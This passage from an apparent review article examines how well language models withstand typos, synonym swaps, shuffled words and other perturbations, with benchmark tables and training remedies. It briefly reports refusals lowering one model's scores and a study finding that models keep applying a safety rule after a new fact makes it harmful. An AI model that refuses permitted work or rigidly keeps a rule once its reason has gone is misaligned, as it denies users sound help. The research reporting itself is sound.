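| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when all sixteen answers had to be right. The lower figure can come from prompts that a model fails every time as well as from erratic answers. GPT-6.2 Astra's first two scores are almost equal, so it rarely gave a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. The 2.2% of answers it got wrong correspond to about 12 prompts, which were spread over enough families to lower its score by 7.6 points. Across all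 the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time and half from results that varied between runs.

Failing one prompt was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the family, which suggests that the model usually had the skill and failed because of a detail. But some variants were harder than others. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and that variant accounted for 78 of the 89 wrong answers. A difference in results between variants is therefore weaker evidence of poor robustness than a difference between two phrasings of one question.

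The prompts are also a biased sample of easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had failed. People found them less trivial than the title implies, with individual testers solving 90.8% of the original prompts without tools. Someone with a 90.8% chance of solving each of four independent prompts would get all four right only 68% of the time, even without repeats.

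Scoring explains little of the shortfall. One model judged the replies, and a second reviewed the failures and marked only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct. Refusals counted as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on whole families from 67.4% to 63.0% but did not affect the scores of the Google and OpenAI models.

Misperceived images caused 73% of the remaining errors. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on text-only families, compared with 64% to 89% on those with images. In about 8% of the errors, the model overlooked a detail that changed the answer, and either solved a familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. The SQuAD systems that Jia and Liang tested had the same weakness.

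Reasoning helped far more here than it did in Brittlebench, at least on tasks with symbols and text. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on families of mathematical and step-by-step tasks rose from 55.1% with little reasoning to 97.5% with a lot, while its score on visual tasks rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. However, Brittlebench tested whether reasoning reduces the extra errors caused by a damaged prompt, while the prompts here were clean.

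## What a failed test shows

When a small edit to a question changes a system's answer, researchers often conclude that the system is less capable than its benchmark scores suggest. Some go further and conclude that it does not understand language. The reasoning usually has four steps:

1. The edit leaves the correct answer unchanged.
2. A competent reader would answer both versions in the same way.
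3. The system answers the original correctly and the edited version wrongly.
4. The system's benchmark score therefore overstates its ability or, in the stronger form of the argument, the system does not understand what it reads.

Every step is open to objections, and a failed test supports the claim about scores much better than the claim about understanding.

### Edits that change the answer

A single wrong letter can turn "What is the capital of Iran?" into a question about Iraq, for which "Tehran" is the wrong answer. A reader who sees only the altered question can't know that the writer meant Iran. An extra zero turns 10 mg of a drug into 100 mg, and a system that gave the same advice about both doses would be dangerous.

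Other edits change the meaning of some texts but not others. Swapping two letters turns "from" into "form", which hardly matters in "a letter form my sister". But the same swap turns "order from Ikea", a search by someone who wants to buy something, into "order form Ikea", which looks like a request for a document. A program that swaps letters at random doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Synonyms are even less reliable, because few words are interchangeable in every context. Some programs take replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. Chiang (2022) points out in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* that these programs ignore which sense the original word has in the sentence. Chiang examined four common methods of replacing words and found that a large share of the replacements were ungrammatical or changed the meaning.

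A change to the input can preserve its meaning and still change the correct answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but can change the correct label. A definition based on the correct answer, like the one Romanou and colleagues use for Brittlebench, is therefore more useful than one based on similarity of meaning.

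### Human checks of altered text

Morris and colleagues checked the output of two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. In one film review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier, BERT, changed the review's label from positive to negative, which looks like a sensible response to the new text.

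The researchers asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both well below 4, which meant "agree". Earlier studies had often asked how similar the two texts were, which is an easier standard to meet because two long texts that differ in one crucial word are still similar.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the required similarity between words and between sentences, and added a grammar checker. People now rated the changes at about 4 on average, but the program seldom managed to mislead BERT. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, in percent:

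| Test data | Original TextFooler | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MNLI (the same task, more varied text) | 95.1 | 14.8 |

Most of the original program's success evidently depended on replacements that people would not accept. But the low figures in the last column exaggerate BERT's robustness. A strict filter leaves fewer words to try, and on the single sentences the program queried BERT only 27 times per text instead of 77. Some attacks may have failed because no permitted replacement was left. BERT's remaining errors are hard to excuse. In one, it classified "Skip the film" as part of a negative review and "Skip the films" as part of a positive one.

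*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports a similar check of several attacks. For every attack, people tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning, whether or not they saw it in context. Some of these attacks use BERT itself to suggest words that fit the sentence, but a word can fit and still change the meaning, as when "The food was good" becomes "The food was cold."

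Searching for failures makes the problem worse, because a faulty edit is more likely than a harmless one to change a system's answer. *Double Perturbation* (2021) provides some evidence. Its program looks for sentences in which replacing one word with a synonym changes a model's prediction. When people labelled the sentiment of 100 such sentences before and after the replacement, their label stayed the same for 71%, compared with 85% for the ordinary sentences the program had started from. The sample is small, but it suggests that the search favoured sentences in which the synonym also changed people's labels.

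The most quoted figure on faulty edits comes from *Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE), by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021). They used 14 methods to alter texts from GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks, and state that around 90% of the altered examples changed the meaning or misled human annotators. Their own breakdown does not support this, because automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone read them. The filters rejected examples that changed too many words or failed to mislead all three models used for selection, but an edit that misleads only some of the models may still be valid.

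Of the examples that people did read, about 30% to 40% failed because fewer than four of five annotators agreed on a label, and another 20% to 30% because the annotators agreed on a different label from the original. People therefore rejected roughly half to two thirds of the examples they read, which is still a serious problem for anyone who uses such examples without checking them.

The objection that an edit changed the correct answer is strong against automatic synonym attacks but fairly weak against ordinary typing errors. Among the automatic methods in AdvGLUE, TextBugger, which misspells important words, produced the examples on which annotators agreed most. In Brittlebench, which did not choose edits for the damage they did, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

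A faulty edit can also make a model's correct behaviour look like a mistake. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to grade short answers to science questions. Replacing words with synonyms reduced its agreement with human graders more than any other perturbation. The researchers looked at two of the answers that the model had rejected after such a change, and one was in fact wrong, because the program had changed the student's "the motor will go on" to "the alarm will go off".

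The other case is less favourable to the model. The program had garbled a correct answer about the hardness of topaz until it was barely readable. Rejecting it was defensible, but the model justified the rejection by saying that the student had named quartz, a word that did not appear in the answer.

### Comparisons with people

Researchers often assume that a competent reader would cope with an altered text. To test this, they have to give people the same original and altered texts as the systems, and score people and systems in the same way. Jia and Liang did this for their distracting sentences and found that scores fell a little for people and a lot for the systems. Most studies of typing errors and paraphrases include no such comparison, and the reading experiments with swapped letters used other texts and mainly measured reading speed.

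AdvGLUE reports human accuracy, which averaged between 85% and 92% depending on the task. But the researchers used the annotators' own majority vote as the correct label, after discarding examples on which fewer than four of five agreed. A high score was therefore almost guaranteed. The score confirms that the remaining examples are clear, but it does not measure how much the alterations affect people.

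People are not perfectly consistent either. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites survey research since the 1980s in which people answered equivalent wordings of a question differently. The study found similar effects when a language model labelled texts. Restructuring the clauses of the instruction shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings, but replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference.

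Nobody concludes from the survey results that the respondents did not understand English. However, surveys often ask for opinions, which people may form on the spot, whereas someone who knows the capital of Iran has little reason to change their answer when the question is reworded. The comparison with surveys is therefore a better defence of a model that classifies ambiguous texts than of one that gets facts wrong.

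Some of what looks like sensitivity to wording may come from texts that have no clear answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares texts on which three human coders agreed with texts on which at least one disagreed. Models' labels generally varied more with the prompt when the coders disagreed, although the strength and even the direction of this relationship differed between models.

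### Old systems and selected failures

A well-documented failure may no longer occur in current systems. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) complains that researchers often cite the failures of old systems as though they applied to new ones. The main example is Jia and Liang's experiment, which later papers used as evidence about "current deep learning systems" although all the systems in it were older than BERT. Bowman compares the F1 scores of one of those systems with two later ones:

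| Test | ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| AddSent | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| AddOneSent | 50 | 72 | 77 |

On AddSent, the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 in two years, so the 2017 result was badly outdated by 2021. Still, XLNet lost 12 points when a single randomly chosen distracting sentence was added to the passage, several times as many as Jia and Liang's human readers lost.

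Bowman also argues that there was no reason to expect newer systems to fail in even the same kinds of ways as old ones. This part of the complaint has held up less well, since irrelevant clauses caused errors in much more capable language models in 2024, and near matches to the question still caused errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's handling of long documents. An old result is safer to use as a hint about what to test than as an estimate of how often a new system will fail.

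The delay is partly unavoidable, because careful analysis takes time. Bowman looked at ten papers from the analysis track of a 2021 conference and found that none studied a model released after summer 2019 and half studied only BERT. The typical gap between a model's release and the publication of the analysis was almost three years. Gaps can be shorter now, but they still exist. For example, the October 2026 version of Brittlebench tests a version of GPT-5 from August 2025.

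Literature reviews make this worse because they tend to set the successes of the newest systems beside the weaknesses of earlier ones, which may lead readers to doubt the successes. Bowman also worries that if researchers tell a company that its system does not understand language, and the company can see that the system works, it may ignore their warnings about real harms, such as bias, as well.

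Some tests contain only cases that a particular system got wrong. If a system answers 99% of a million questions correctly, its 10,000 mistakes are more than enough for a test on which it scores zero, but that score would not measure its ability. Similar systems will also do badly on the test. Bowman notes that one could build such a test for a careful human annotator by collecting the cases in which that person disagreed with the majority.

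AdvGLUE kept automatically altered examples only if they misled a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. A large BERT model, trained separately from the one used for selection, averaged 85.8% on the ordinary GLUE tasks but 33.7% on AdvGLUE, which is worse than random guessing. A model that got no useful information from the altered texts would have scored about the same as random guessing, so the low score comes at least partly from the way the examples were selected.

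The selection doesn't explain the whole drop, because ELECTRA, which Wang and colleagues had not used to choose examples, also fell, from 93.2% to 41.7%. The examples must therefore exploit weaknesses that several models share. They are useful for finding such weaknesses and for comparing models that weren't used in the selection, but not for estimating how often any model fails in normal use.

### From lower scores to a lack of understanding

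If the edits preserve the answer and resemble what users write, the modest conclusion follows without any theory of understanding. The benchmark used clean text, users do not, and the system will be less accurate for them than the benchmark suggests. How much less depends on how common the errors are. If a share p of questions contain an error and accuracy on those questions is d points lower, overall accuracy falls by

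p × d.

If 10% of questions contain errors and accuracy on those questions is five points lower, the benchmark overstates the system's overall accuracy by only half a point. The average can hide larger losses for some users, such as people with dyslexia or people writing in a second language.

The strong conclusion needs evidence about how the system reaches its answers. Its defenders usually point to shortcuts, such as the word matching of the early SQuAD systems. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer in the training data and the benchmark but fails elsewhere. A system that succeeds only by using shortcuts has not learned the task the benchmark was supposed to test.

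Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* how a language model can learn a shortcut based on grammar. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on about 21,600 examples of facts, such as which country a place is in. Each kind of fact always appeared in the same grammatical pattern, and all the patterns stated only that two things were connected. A model could therefore work out what sort of answer to give from either the facts or the pattern.

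The model with 13 billion parameters completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern. When the researchers put the same facts into a pattern from a different subject, its accuracy fell to 40%, although the new sentence still stated only that the two things were connected. Replacing words in the usual pattern with their opposites left 93% of the answers unchanged. The model had evidently learned to rely on the pattern and to make little use of some of the words in it.

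In a more extreme example, the best known from this work, a model was asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of word types as "Where is Paris located?", and still answered "France". This was not typical, as the three fine-tuned instruction models gave the original answer only 13% to 24% of the time when nonsense words filled the usual pattern. The experiment shows only that models can learn such a shortcut when researchers build it into the training data.

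Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested models without this fine-tuning. On a tweet sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 85% when synonyms replaced words in a familiar instruction and 48% when the instruction followed a pattern from another subject, so the model did depend on the pattern. But its accuracy fell to 46% when opposites replaced the words, which means that, unlike the fine-tuned models, it often reacted to the change in meaning.

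The main reply to the strong conclusion is that a mistake need not show missing knowledge. Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how well the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. A tired person who misreads a sentence still knows the language. Similarly, a model might be able to answer a question but fail because of an odd layout or a misspelled word.

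Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, found direct evidence of such a gap. They gave models multiple-choice dilemmas in which one action was clearly the safest, then added a fact that made this action harmful. For instance, waiting before stopping a computer process is normally cautious, but not if the process is encrypting a file server. Models often still chose the original action. For 320 of these failures, drawn from three models, the researchers asked the models directly what the original action would lead to. The models correctly predicted the harm in 271 cases (84.7%).

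In most of these cases, the models could work out the consequence but did not act on it. A wrong choice is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks knowledge. The models' answers to the direct question do not show that they fully understood the dilemmas, because the question drew their attention to the fact they had neglected. Carelessness does not fully explain the failures either, because when Choi and Kwon told seven models to work out the best option again under the current circumstances, the failure rate fell only from 25.0% to 19.9%.

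A single failed example could result from either a shortcut or a slip, but the pattern of failures can help to distinguish them. If a system relies on matching words, a tester should be able to predict its wrong answers by moving those words around, as Gan and Ng did with their misleading paraphrases. If its answers change unpredictably, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, a slip is more plausible.

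Part of the dispute is about the word "understand". Bowman discusses a 2020 argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, if meaning is the relation between language and the world. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition but points out that it can't be used to predict how well a system will handle text-only tasks. Under the same definition, a system trained only on text would not have learned meaning even if it never made a mistake with misspelled questions, so robustness tests can't settle this part of the dispute.

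### Keeping the answer when the meaning has changed

A system can also fail by giving the same answer to texts that mean different things. Shuffling the words of a sentence usually destroys its meaning, yet many models from around 2020 hardly reacted. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on six tasks with two possible labels. They took examples that the models had classified correctly, with equal numbers for each label, and reordered one sentence in each. The table shows the share of predictions that stayed the same, in percent:

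| Task | All words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7 | 71.8 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 75.7 | 85.9 |
| Are two Quora questions duplicates? | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| Do two news sentences mean the same? | 83.9 | 96.5 |
| Is the review positive? | 84.0 | 97.8 |
| Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4 | 94.3 |

A model that gives the same answer after the words of its input are shuffled has not always failed. If someone shuffles "the film's performances are thrilling", a person can still guess that the review is positive. Two questions about different subjects are still different questions when the words of one are out of order.

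The result for duplicate questions is harder to defend. Half of the pairs were duplicates, so even if the models labeled every pair of different questions correctly after shuffling, they must still have labeled at least 66% of the true duplicates as duplicates (2 × 83.2 − 100). Swapping two nouns turned one question into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" A system that treats this as equivalent to the original is matching words, even if it scores well on the benchmark.

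The models could detect changes in word order. On the grammar task they classified most shuffled sentences as ungrammatical, which is why only about half of the predictions stayed the same. They apparently used word order when the training task required it, but not when the words alone were usually enough. This fits the shortcut explanation, but it also suggests that the tasks were partly at fault.

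In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) used a task in which a system must label one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. They made 100 shuffled versions of each pair, reordering both sentences so that no word kept its original place. For 98.7% of the pairs, a RoBERTa model gave the original label to at least one shuffled version.

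This figure attracted attention but shows very little, because a system guessing among three labels would almost certainly hit the right one at least once in 100 attempts. A more informative result is that when RoBERTa had classified the original correctly, it gave the same label to 70.7% of the shuffled versions on average, compared with about 33% for guessing.

Sinha and colleagues also asked two experts to label 200 shuffled pairs. The experts scored 58% and 38%, which the researchers describe as much worse than RoBERTa. But the researchers had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so its score was 100% by design. On the half of the pairs whose unshuffled originals RoBERTa had also labelled correctly, the better expert scored 65%, not far from the model's average of 70.7%. The words alone evidently contain a good deal of information about the answer, which people can use too.

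Training RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled sentences reduced the share of examples with at least one accepted shuffle from 98.4% to 32.8%, without reducing accuracy on normal sentences. The model could distinguish shuffled from normal text, but its original training did not require this.

Some recent work on shuffling still uses older models. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) extends the question to five languages but tests mBERT and XLM-R, which date from 2018 and 2019. It also describes the earlier evidence as mixed. In some studies, models trained on shuffled text still performed well, while in others, shuffling made models much worse at filling in missing words.

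Edits that change one important word give better evidence about newer models. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 programming exercises from LeetCode and replaced words such as "max" and "min" with their opposites, making up to ten such changes in sequence. They ran each model's solution to the edited exercise on the tests for the original. If it still passed, the model had ignored the change. Solutions from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed the original tests in only 54% of cases.

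The share of correct adaptations was probably lower, because a program that didn't work also counted as a reaction, and the models failed about 8% to 15% of the exercises even before any change. However, the name of the function to be written stayed the same, which could conflict with the instructions. For example, a model might be told to find a minimum in a function whose name mentioned a maximum. With a neutral name, 66% of the solutions failed the original tests. Versions of the models that reason at length did no better.

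The same models still passed the original tests about 85% of the time as the researchers deleted more and more of the instructions, as long as the function name remained. The models probably recognised a well-known exercise and wrote its standard solution. If so, a score that would look excellent in an ordinary robustness test measured their memory of LeetCode more than their ability to read damaged instructions.

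Choi and Kwon's experiment covers later models and other kinds of task. The table shows how often five of their twelve models kept an answer after a new fact had made it wrong, in percent, counting only cases in which the original answer was right:

| Model | Safety dilemmas | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8 | 10.7 |
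| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6 | 21.8 |

All twelve models did worse on the safety dilemmas, with an average failure rate of 32.4% compared with 15.1% for common sense. Training models to follow safety rules may make them keep applying a rule after the reason for it has gone. In a sample of 88 items, human checkers confirmed that the new fact had the intended effect in 94.3%, so a few of the failures may be errors in the test, which makes the smaller failure rates less certain.

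Keeping the old answer is also reasonable if the new information may be false. When Choi and Kwon told seven of the models that the update was unverified, the average share of unchanged answers rose from 25.0% to 44.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 17.2% to 78.1%.

### Why invariance tests need a counterpart

An invariance test rewards a system for not changing its answer, so it can't detect a system that ignores meaningful changes. Suppose a tester reorders the words of 100 questions without changing the correct answer and reorders another 100 so that the answer does change. Three invented systems might respond as follows:

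| System | Answer stays the same when it should (%) | Answer changes correctly when it should (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer to everything | 100 | 0 |
| Considers which words occur but not their order | 100 | 0 |
| Reads carefully but makes occasional mistakes | 95 | 95 |

The careful system comes last in the first column, the only one an invariance test measures. If the test also required correct answers to the original questions, it would expose the system that always gives the same answer, but not the one that ignores word order, which may get most of those questions right.

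Choi and Kwon combine the two requirements in one score. If A is a model's accuracy before the new fact and R its accuracy afterwards, the score is their harmonic mean,

2AR / (A + R),

which is low if either of them is low. On dilemmas about limited resources, Llama-3.1-8B was right 96% of the time before the new fact and 12% afterwards. An ordinary average would give it 54%, but the harmonic mean is only 21.3%.

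When the output is free text, even high similarity between two replies can be misleading. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of short cases, with and without irrelevant material. The length of the lists often changed, but their content generally did not. The stable content could mean that the models identified what mattered, or that their lists were equally poor both times. The study therefore recommends checking the quality of the original replies as well.

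Tests that change an input's meaning take more work to build than invariance tests, which need no labelled answers. If an edit is supposed to change the answer, someone has to determine the new one, and mistakes in doing so produce false failures, just as bad synonyms do.

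## Methods for making systems robust

Developers can try to prevent these failures by changing the training data, correcting the input before it reaches the system, changing how the system represents words, or changing the prompt. Most of these remedies help with only some kinds of perturbation, and several lower performance on clean text.

### Training on noisy text

The most direct way to make a system robust is to put errors into its training text. Belinkov and Bisk made noisy copies of their training sentences, left the English translations unchanged, and trained charCNN on the copies instead of the originals. These are the BLEU scores for French. The average also includes tests on text with swapped letters and on words whose middle letters were scrambled.

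| Training text | Clean | Full scramble | Keyboard | Natural | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 | 15.03 |
| Full scramble | 39.53 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 | 29.60 |
| Keyboard errors | 38.49 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 | 19.10 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 | 15.54 |
| All three mixed | 36.97 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 | 35.70 |

Training on keyboard errors almost eliminated the damage from keyboard errors but did not reduce the damage from natural ones. Training on the mixture worked for every type of error it contained, but lowered the score on clean text by 5.6 points. The mixture's score on natural errors is probably too high, because the misspellings in the training and test sets came from the same lists. The model could have learned a listed misspelling as if it were an ordinary French word.

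Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They left 60% of the words in the training text alone and gave the rest one random error each: a missing letter, an extra letter, a wrong letter or a swap, in equal shares. They then tested the system on natural errors that it had not seen in training:

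| Source language | Words misspelled in the test (%) | BLEU, clean training | BLEU, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0 | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| German | 2.4 | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| German | 39.4 | 12.49 | 23.34 |
| French | 0 | 39.61 | 39.94 |
| French | 3.3 | 37.34 | 38.49 |
| French | 53.7 | 11.48 | 19.43 |
| Czech | 0 | 27.48 | 27.09 |
| Czech | 1.6 | 26.63 | 26.51 |
| Czech | 24.5 | 16.64 | 18.91 |

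At the highest error rates, training on noisy data recovered about half of the lost BLEU in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. At rates of 2% or 3%, which are closer to everyday writing, only French gained at least one BLEU point.

The two studies probably disagree because they used different synthetic errors. Belinkov and Bisk's programs never dropped or added a letter, although missing letters were common among the natural errors. When Karpukhin and colleagues removed deletions from their mixture, the score on heavily misspelled German fell from 23.34 to 14.96, not far above the 12.49 of the system trained on clean text. Removing swaps lowered it only to 23.07. Synthetic noise can therefore prepare a system for natural errors if it resembles them. The experiment did not test other differences between the studies. Karpukhin and colleagues generated new errors on each pass through the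 training text. They also left most words intact, which may be why their system lost so little on clean text.

Noisy training made no clear difference on MTNT's Reddit comments, where BLEU went from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Training on real examples did help in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Robustness via Data Augmentation* (Li and Specia, 2019), where fine-tuning a French–English system on about 19,000 translated Reddit comments raised its MTNT score from 34.41 to 40.16.

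Much of that improvement may have come from learning how people write on Reddit rather than from learning to cope with errors. For English to French, Li and Specia also fine-tuned a system on transcripts of talks. Accurate human transcripts raised its MTNT score from 30.12 to 34.15, while error-ridden automatic transcripts raised it only to 31.09 at best. On a later Reddit test set, changing the quotation marks and apostrophes in the output to match those in the reference translations added 4.36 points. A higher BLEU score on this kind of text is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

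### Correcting the input first

A spelling corrector can sit in front of any system, including a commercial one that the developer can't retrain. Belinkov and Bisk ran text with natural errors through Google's spell-checker, accepted its first suggestion each time, and gave the result to Google Translate. BLEU rose from 16.7 to 21.4 for French and from 18.6 to 25.0 for German, still far below the 43.3 and 38.7 for clean text. For Czech, it fell from 12.3 to 11.2. The checker often offered a long list of Czech word forms, and choosing the right one would have required good knowledge of Czech grammar.

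Peters and Martins compared two correctors for English. JamSpell is a simple program that corrects a word based on its immediate neighbours and processes more than 10,000 tokens a second on a laptop. mT5 is a neural network with 1.2 billion parameters that they trained to correct whole sentences. When at least half of the words had errors, mT5 raised the COMET score of OPUS, their weakest translation system, by more than 40 points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction than without it. On clean text, mT5 never lowered the score by more than 0.11 points, and JamSpell never lowered it by more than half a point.

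Both correctors lowered the scores of all four systems on English Reddit comments by at least one point. Those comments contain few misspellings to fix and many unusual but intended words that a corrector can damage. With Tower as the translator, correction with mT5 improved 29.2% of the translations and made 34.5% worse. Choosing the best of the three versions of each comment (uncorrected or corrected by either corrector) would have raised every system's score by about a point, but Peters and Martins needed the reference translations to make that choice.

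Correction did no better with Korean typing errors. Lee and Lee ran their misspelled examination questions through KoGEC, a Korean grammar corrector, before giving them to four language models. Accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +0.5 points, depending on the model and the type of error. KoGEC repaired some simple errors but missed wrong syllables that were well formed. It also rewrote one badly garbled question about "accounting information" as a fluent question about "information". Such a rewrite is worse than the original error because it leaves the model no sign that something is missing.

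### Changing how the system represents words

Belinkov and Bisk also built a translation system that can't be confused by scrambled letters. Their meanChar represents a word of n letters as the average of the vectors c₁ to cₙ for its letters,

w = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n,

so "noise" and "nosie" are identical to it, as are "form" and "from". It scored 34.26 on French, whether or not the letters were in order. That is about eight points less than charCNN scored on clean text. On keyboard errors meanChar scored only 4.27, and in Czech it hardly worked at all, with 3.73 on clean text compared with charCNN's 25.99. Czech words change their form a great deal, and Belinkov and Bisk suspect that averaging the letters loses too much of this information.

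Training achieved the same tolerance with a smaller loss in performance. The charCNN model trained on fully scrambled French scored about 39.5 on both clean and scrambled text. The researchers found that it gave nearly equal weight to letters in different positions, so it had learned something close to averaging on its own.

A system can also read single characters or bytes (the units in which computers store characters), so that a typing error changes only a small part of the input. Peters and Martins describe the evidence that this improves robustness as mixed, and char2char was not robust even though it reads characters. Such models are also much slower because their inputs are longer. An English word averages fewer than one and a half tokens in the systems Peters and Martins tested, but about five characters. In a standard language model, attention compares every position with every other,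 so a text with four times as many positions needs sixteen times as many comparisons. Researchers have also trained translation systems on images of text. None of these designs can be added to an existing model, so they are impractical for anyone who can't afford to train a large one from scratch.

### Training for equal outputs

Noisy training teaches a system the right answer to an altered input. Consistency training also penalises it for treating the altered input x′ differently from the original x. The quantity to minimise is

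L = L_task + λ D(f(x), f(x′)),

where L_task measures errors on the task, D measures the difference between the two outputs, and λ sets how much that difference counts. Without the first term, a system could make D zero by always giving the same answer, as the small medical model did.

For long outputs, an average difference can hide a serious mistake, such as one wrong number in a summary. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, therefore split the output into segments and measure how far the meaning of each one drifts when the input changes. If the drifts are d₁ to d_U, the penalty is

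(1/U) Σ dᵤ + (1/β) log Σ exp(β dᵤ).

The first term is the average drift, and for large β the second is close to the largest drift. If nine segments stay the same and one drifts by 0.5, the average is 0.05, but the second term is close to 0.5.

They compared this method with SMART, an older one that treats the output as a whole. The table shows by what percentage the ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, changed when they altered the source articles:

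| Model and articles | Typing errors and deletions, SMART | Typing errors and deletions, segments | Paraphrase, SMART | Paraphrase, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| BART, BBC news | 1.1 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| T5, biomedical | 5.1 | 32.3 | 5.2 | – |
| Mistral-7B, biomedical | 8.9 | 8.0 | 22.2 | 9.0 |

The segment method helped with paraphrases in all three cases where results were available, but it sometimes did much worse with typing errors. For Mistral-7B, its summaries also changed more in meaning than SMART's, even though their scores fell less. The main comparison does not include a model with ordinary fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much either method helped.

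Two studies report better results from training on paraphrased questions. *RoParQ* trained small models to reason about differently worded versions of a question and found that they became about as robust as larger ones. *Hallucination-R1* used its misleading paraphrases to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and reported that the benefit carried over to paraphrases written by other models. The study's strictest score requires a correct answer to every paraphrase.

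### Tuning on perturbed instructions

Developers can also add noise during instruction tuning. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tuned four models on about 123,000 instructions with their responses. They altered between none and all of the instructions by misspelling, shuffling, deleting, replacing or inserting words. They then tested the models on MMLU and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with all the test instructions altered in the same ways. These are the accuracies in percent:

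| Model and test | Not tuned | Tuned on clean instructions | Tuned on altered instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MMLU | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, MMLU | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, BBH | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBH | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, BBH | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
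| Llama-3.1-70B, BBH | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

Most of the gains from altering the instructions are under one point. The largest, 3.2 points for the small Qwen model on BBH, only recovered most of what the model had lost from tuning on clean instructions. The arithmetic results are not usable. The small Qwen model's accuracy fell from about 81% to 13% when a quarter of the instructions were altered, then rose to 45% when all of them were, which suggests a fault in the scoring.

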